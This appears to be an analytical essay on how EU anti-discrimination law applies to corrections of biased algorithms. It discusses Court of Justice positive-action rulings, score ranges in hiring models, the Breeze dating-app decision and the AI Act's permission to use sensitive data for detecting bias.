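EU law bans direct discrimination with few exceptions. It bans indirect discrimination unless the organisation can show that its rule serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does no disproportionate harm. The law sets no fixed numerical threshold for this. Weerts (2026) points out in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that the American four-fifths rule has no force in the Netherlands.

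Positive action ranges from job advertising and training aimed at women to quotas. EU directives allow member states to take these measures but generally don't require them to. According to Weerts and colleagues, some countries oblige both public bodies and companies to take positive action, while others leave out the private sector. A correction that is lawful in one country may therefore lack a legal basis in another. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice declined to find a general duty to take positive action, holding that an employer's pension scheme did not have to take account of the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying.

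### Four cases about hiring women

The Court generally accepts outreach, but it has been strict about preferences in hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995), an employer considered a man and a woman equally qualified for a job as section manager and chose the woman because women were underrepresented in that pay bracket. The Court ruled against the employer because its policy gave women "absolute and unconditional priority".

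The policy in *Marschall* (1997) also preferred equally qualified women, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court upheld the policy. Lawyers call this kind of exception a saving clause, and a quota now needs one to be lawful.

In *Badeck* (2000), the Court allowed a minimum percentage of women tied to their share of the graduates and students in each discipline. It again ruled out automatic preference and required an objective assessment of every candidate's personal situation.

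In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court struck down a policy that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Weerts and colleagues add that judgements of who is "better qualified" can disadvantage women. The woman in that case had more administrative experience, which did not count as decisive, and women often take on work that assessors value less.

These cases give a designer four conditions to check:

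- *Equal qualifications*: the preference only decides between equally qualified candidates.
- *No automatic priority*: belonging to the favoured group does not guarantee the job.
- *Individual review*: somebody considers each candidate's circumstances and can choose the candidate from the other group.
- *Proportionality*: the preference is no larger than the group's underrepresentation justifies.

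A Dutch case illustrates proportionality. In 2019, Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found this too blunt but approved a version restricted to disciplines with fewer than 35% women. Even the narrower version seems hard to reconcile with *Kalanke*, since men cannot be hired for the reserved vacancies. The Institute's decisions are advisory, and the Court of Justice might be stricter.

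### A score of 0.90 against 0.92

Weerts and colleagues ask whether an employer could hire a woman whom a model scores at 0.90 over a man it scores at 0.92. If the scores measure qualifications exactly, the man is better qualified and *Abrahamsson* forbids choosing the woman over him. But the scores may be less precise than their two decimal places imply. Suppose each score is a candidate's chance of doing the job well, and the employer has records of 400 past hires at each score. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' success rates would be about 4 percentage points, twice the gap between these candidates' scores.

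One solution is to treat candidates as equally qualified if their scores fall within a set range, such as 0.05, and to prefer the underrepresented group within it. But if the range were 0.2, a woman scoring 0.4 would count as equally qualified as a man scoring 0.6, and preferring her would be the same as setting separate cut-offs at those scores. The employer should base the range on the measured error in the scores, not on how many women it wants to hire.

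Ties within a range can also form chains. With a range of 0.05, a woman at 0.90 ties with a man at 0.94, who ties with a man at 0.98, but she doesn't tie with the second man. An employer filling several jobs needs to decide in advance which comparisons count.

Even a well-chosen range fails the Court's test if software always picks the woman within it. A manager has to actually review both candidates and be free to choose the man. The employer could check this by recording how often managers depart from the software's recommendation. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. In *Schufa* (2023), the Court applied that restriction to an automated credit score because a bank relied heavily on it when deciding on a loan.

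### Separate cut-offs and hidden quotas

Separate cut-offs can fail the test in different ways, depending on whether places are limited. Suppose an employer in the 2,000-applicant example hires 700 men and 500 women using a cut-off of 0.6. If it then creates 200 more jobs and gives them all to women who scored 0.4, every man it refuses has a score of 0.4 or lower, so no woman has displaced a better-qualified man. But the employer has refused 200 men who scored 0.4 without considering them individually, which gives the women automatic priority. It might fix this by reviewing all the candidates who scored 0.4 and using sex only to break ties.

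If the employer has only 1,200 jobs, selecting equal numbers of men and women means hiring 100 women at 0.4 instead of 100 men at 0.6. A saving clause would not make that policy lawful, because the men are better qualified.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that the Court would probably reject most corrections that enforce demographic parity or equalized odds when base rates differ. This includes constraints applied during training, which they say produce "hidden" quotas. Hidden quotas also make individual review harder, because a manager who can't tell which candidates the constraint moved up can't identify the men it disadvantaged or give them the consideration that the Court requires.

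### Three false assumptions of neutrality

These limits apply only to positive action. Weerts and colleagues argue that people who treat every correction as positive action wrongly assume that the uncorrected system was neutral. They identify three such mistakes, which they call *neutrality fallacies*.

The data may not be neutral. A recruiter may be slower to see ambition or self-confidence in a woman than in a man, and a model trained on that recruiter's decisions will learn to underrate women. If the recruiter's bias is discriminatory, so is a model that reproduces it. Correcting this measurement error removes men's unfair advantage, and Weerts and colleagues count that as preventing discrimination.

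The model may not be neutral either, because training usually minimises errors across everyone, which can leave a small group with a higher error rate. Heart disease can present differently in women, so a model that uses a patient's sex may make better predictions. Giving a small group more weight in training can also help, but it may distort the scores. Suppose the training data describe 900 men, 5% of whom have a disease, and 100 women, 20% of whom have it. Overall, 6.5% are ill. If the designer counts each woman nine times, the share rises to 12.5%, and a model trained on the weighted data may overestimate risk in the population as a whole.

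Finally, the *decision-making* may not be neutral even if the predictions are accurate, because the predictions alone don't determine who should get more help. Austria's public employment service used a model to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, and gave less help to those with the best and the worst prospects. The service described the system as objective. Sweden uses similar predictions to give people with the worst prospects more help.

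Clinics face a similar choice when they double-book appointments for patients who seem unlikely to turn up. In a study that Weerts and colleagues cite, groups with a higher predicted risk of missing appointments waited longer as a result. Scheduling to minimise the wait for the group that would wait longest reduced the disparity at a similar cost.

### Where the argument runs out

The argument is strongest for data, as long as the employer can show that a measurement error exists and estimate its size. In the training programme, 150 of the 200 extra places for women would then prevent discrimination, and the other 50 would be positive action and would have to meet the Court's conditions.

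The argument about models is less certain, partly because courts have rarely ruled on it. Weerts and colleagues think using a protected characteristic as an input may be lawful if it improves predictions for one group without harming another. But when places are limited, moving one person up a ranking moves somebody else down. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court also rejected the use of sex in setting insurance premiums as a proxy for factors such as life expectancy and driving behaviour.

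The Netherlands Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) is stricter in its own guidance, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026). Under this guidance, using a protected characteristic as a variable is direct discrimination unless a legal exception applies. A designer who adds sex to a hiring model to make it more accurate for women could therefore need an exception, even though the aim is to prevent discrimination.

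The argument is weakest for decision-making. Austria's policy was not neutral, but a replacement could still be a preference. Weerts and colleagues concede that a policy that explicitly favours a group could be positive action. They also call the line between prevention and positive action artificial, because it depends on which version of society people take as the starting point. This is a reasonable criticism of the law, but it also makes their own distinction harder to apply, because a designer can't rely on an artificial line to tell which corrections are safe.

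They propose a legal duty to take active steps against algorithmic discrimination. Organisations would have to justify their prediction targets and how they act on predictions, and take account of differences in accuracy between groups. They model this on employers' duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Such a duty would give designers clearer instructions, but judges would still have to decide when a correction had gone too far.

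The existing test for indirect discrimination partly answers the question. If an employer can't justify its uncorrected scores, changing them prevents discrimination. If the employer can justify them, for example because more men have experience that is essential to the job, raising women's scores looks like a preference. Many cases will be less clear, because judges weigh the harm to a group against the employer's aim and can disagree about the result. Weerts's 2026 report treats corrections for inaccurate models and bad data as clearly preventive, but describes where to draw the line as a complicated normative question when the data reflect real inequality.

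Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector for that report, and none used the classic debiasing methods. Several preferred to find the cause of a disparity and address it directly. Under the Institute's guidance, an organisation that finds an unjustified disparity and can't fix it may not use the algorithm.

### The Breeze case

In September 2023, the Institute had to decide whether a correction would prevent discrimination or give preferential treatment. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, shows its users a few profiles a day, chosen by the estimated chance that two people will like each other. Some users had complained of seeing too little ethnic diversity. Breeze analyst Thomas Crul wrote in a post, quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Breeze looks to fix its discriminatory AI*, that the algorithm might be reinforcing "human prejudices".

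According to de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Breeze reasoned that dark-skinned users would get fewer likes because most of its users were light-skinned and people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity. An algorithm that favoured profiles with a high chance of a match would then show dark-skinned users less often. Breeze asked whether it could adjust the algorithm to promote diversity, and whether increasing dark-skinned users' chances of a match would amount to preferential treatment.

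The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity and no access to users' photos. It did find indirect discrimination, because the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often. Breeze had offered no justification for this, so the Institute concluded that the company was both allowed and required to change the algorithm. The change would not be preferential treatment, because it would put dark-skinned users in a more equal position.

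This supports Weerts and colleagues' argument, but the decision rests on Breeze's assumptions, which the Institute accepted without a statistical analysis. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find these assumptions plausible and cite research showing that recommendation systems often promote popular items more than their popularity warrants. They also think Breeze might have been able to justify the algorithm as a necessary way of finding matches. If so, the company may never have broken the law, and its correction would have been harder to classify as prevention under the justification test.

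The decision also leaves the size of the correction unclear. Suppose light-skinned users' profiles lead to a match 10% of the times Breeze shows them, and dark-skinned users' profiles 8% of the time. An algorithm that always shows the profile most likely to lead to a match might hardly ever show dark-skinned users. Showing their profiles 80% as often as light-skinned users' profiles would stop the algorithm from exaggerating users' preferences. Showing both groups equally often would also offset the preferences themselves, which the Institute said users are legally free to have. The Institute's reasoning supports moving towards equality, but not showing dark-skinned users more often than everyone else.

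In February 2025, the Institute applied the same law to Facebook and found that the company had indirectly discriminated against women by showing ads for jobs such as mechanic mainly to men and ads for jobs such as receptionist mainly to women. By the reasoning in the Breeze case, a correction like the one Meta built for American housing ads could count as prevention in the Netherlands, as long as it did not overcorrect.

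Breeze's algorithm has changed since the decision. According to a description that Breeze updated on 18 November 2026, it now converts the text and photos in each profile into a numerical summary and compares these summaries. Photos can reveal skin colour, so the finding of no direct discrimination may no longer hold. Breeze also lets users join communities. To avoid introducing bias, the algorithm ignores what a community is about, such as a nationality, but if a user shares a community with someone, it uses how often that user has liked the community's members. Breeze admits that this can still reflect preferences connected with ethnicity.

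Leaving out ethnicity data doesn't show whether dark-skinned users now have a fair chance of being seen. To measure that directly, Breeze would need to know users' ethnicity, which it did not ask for at the time of the decision.

### Using sensitive data to find and correct bias

EU data protection law forbids organisations from processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced that exception with a wider one in a new Article 4a. The new exception also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

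Under Article 4a, an organisation may process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
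- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

In the preamble, the European Union justifies the wider permission by noting that harmful bias can also come from organisations that use a system, or from systems outside the high-risk category. One example is a tool that scores applications for public permits. According to National Law Review, EU data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

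A dating app could plausibly use the new permission. Article 4a refers in particular to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, and Breeze's algorithm learns from how people respond to the profiles it selects for them. But the permission for systems outside the high-risk category creates no duty to look for bias, so a company that doesn't want to know whether its system is biased can still avoid collecting the data, though it would remain liable under discrimination law.

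Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias and correct it, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for many of these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Providers can already use sensitive data to prepare.

The conditions may also complicate outside audits. Weerts describes a Dutch tool that lets government bodies have their algorithms tested through a third party without seeing the sensitive data themselves. Auditors also used Statistics Netherlands' data on migration background to examine checks on student grants. Where an organisation can have its algorithm tested in such ways, it may struggle to show that it needs to collect the data itself. But the statistics office's data don't cover religion or sexual orientation, and the ban on access by other parties seems to stop an organisation that collects such data from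 giving them to an outside auditor.

Article 4a suits audits and retraining better than separate cut-offs by ethnicity. An auditor can compare error rates, help to fix the model and then delete the data, but a company needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it uses separate cut-offs. Sex is not a special category of personal data, so a company doesn't need permission under Article 4a to set different cut-offs by sex, but it does need a defence under equality law.

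The permission to process data also does not permit favouring a group. An employer might use ethnicity data to discover that its model underrates applicants of Turkish origin, and then collect better data or retrain the model. If it instead added points to all their scores, it would still have to show that the bonus only corrected the error or that it met the Court's conditions for positive action.
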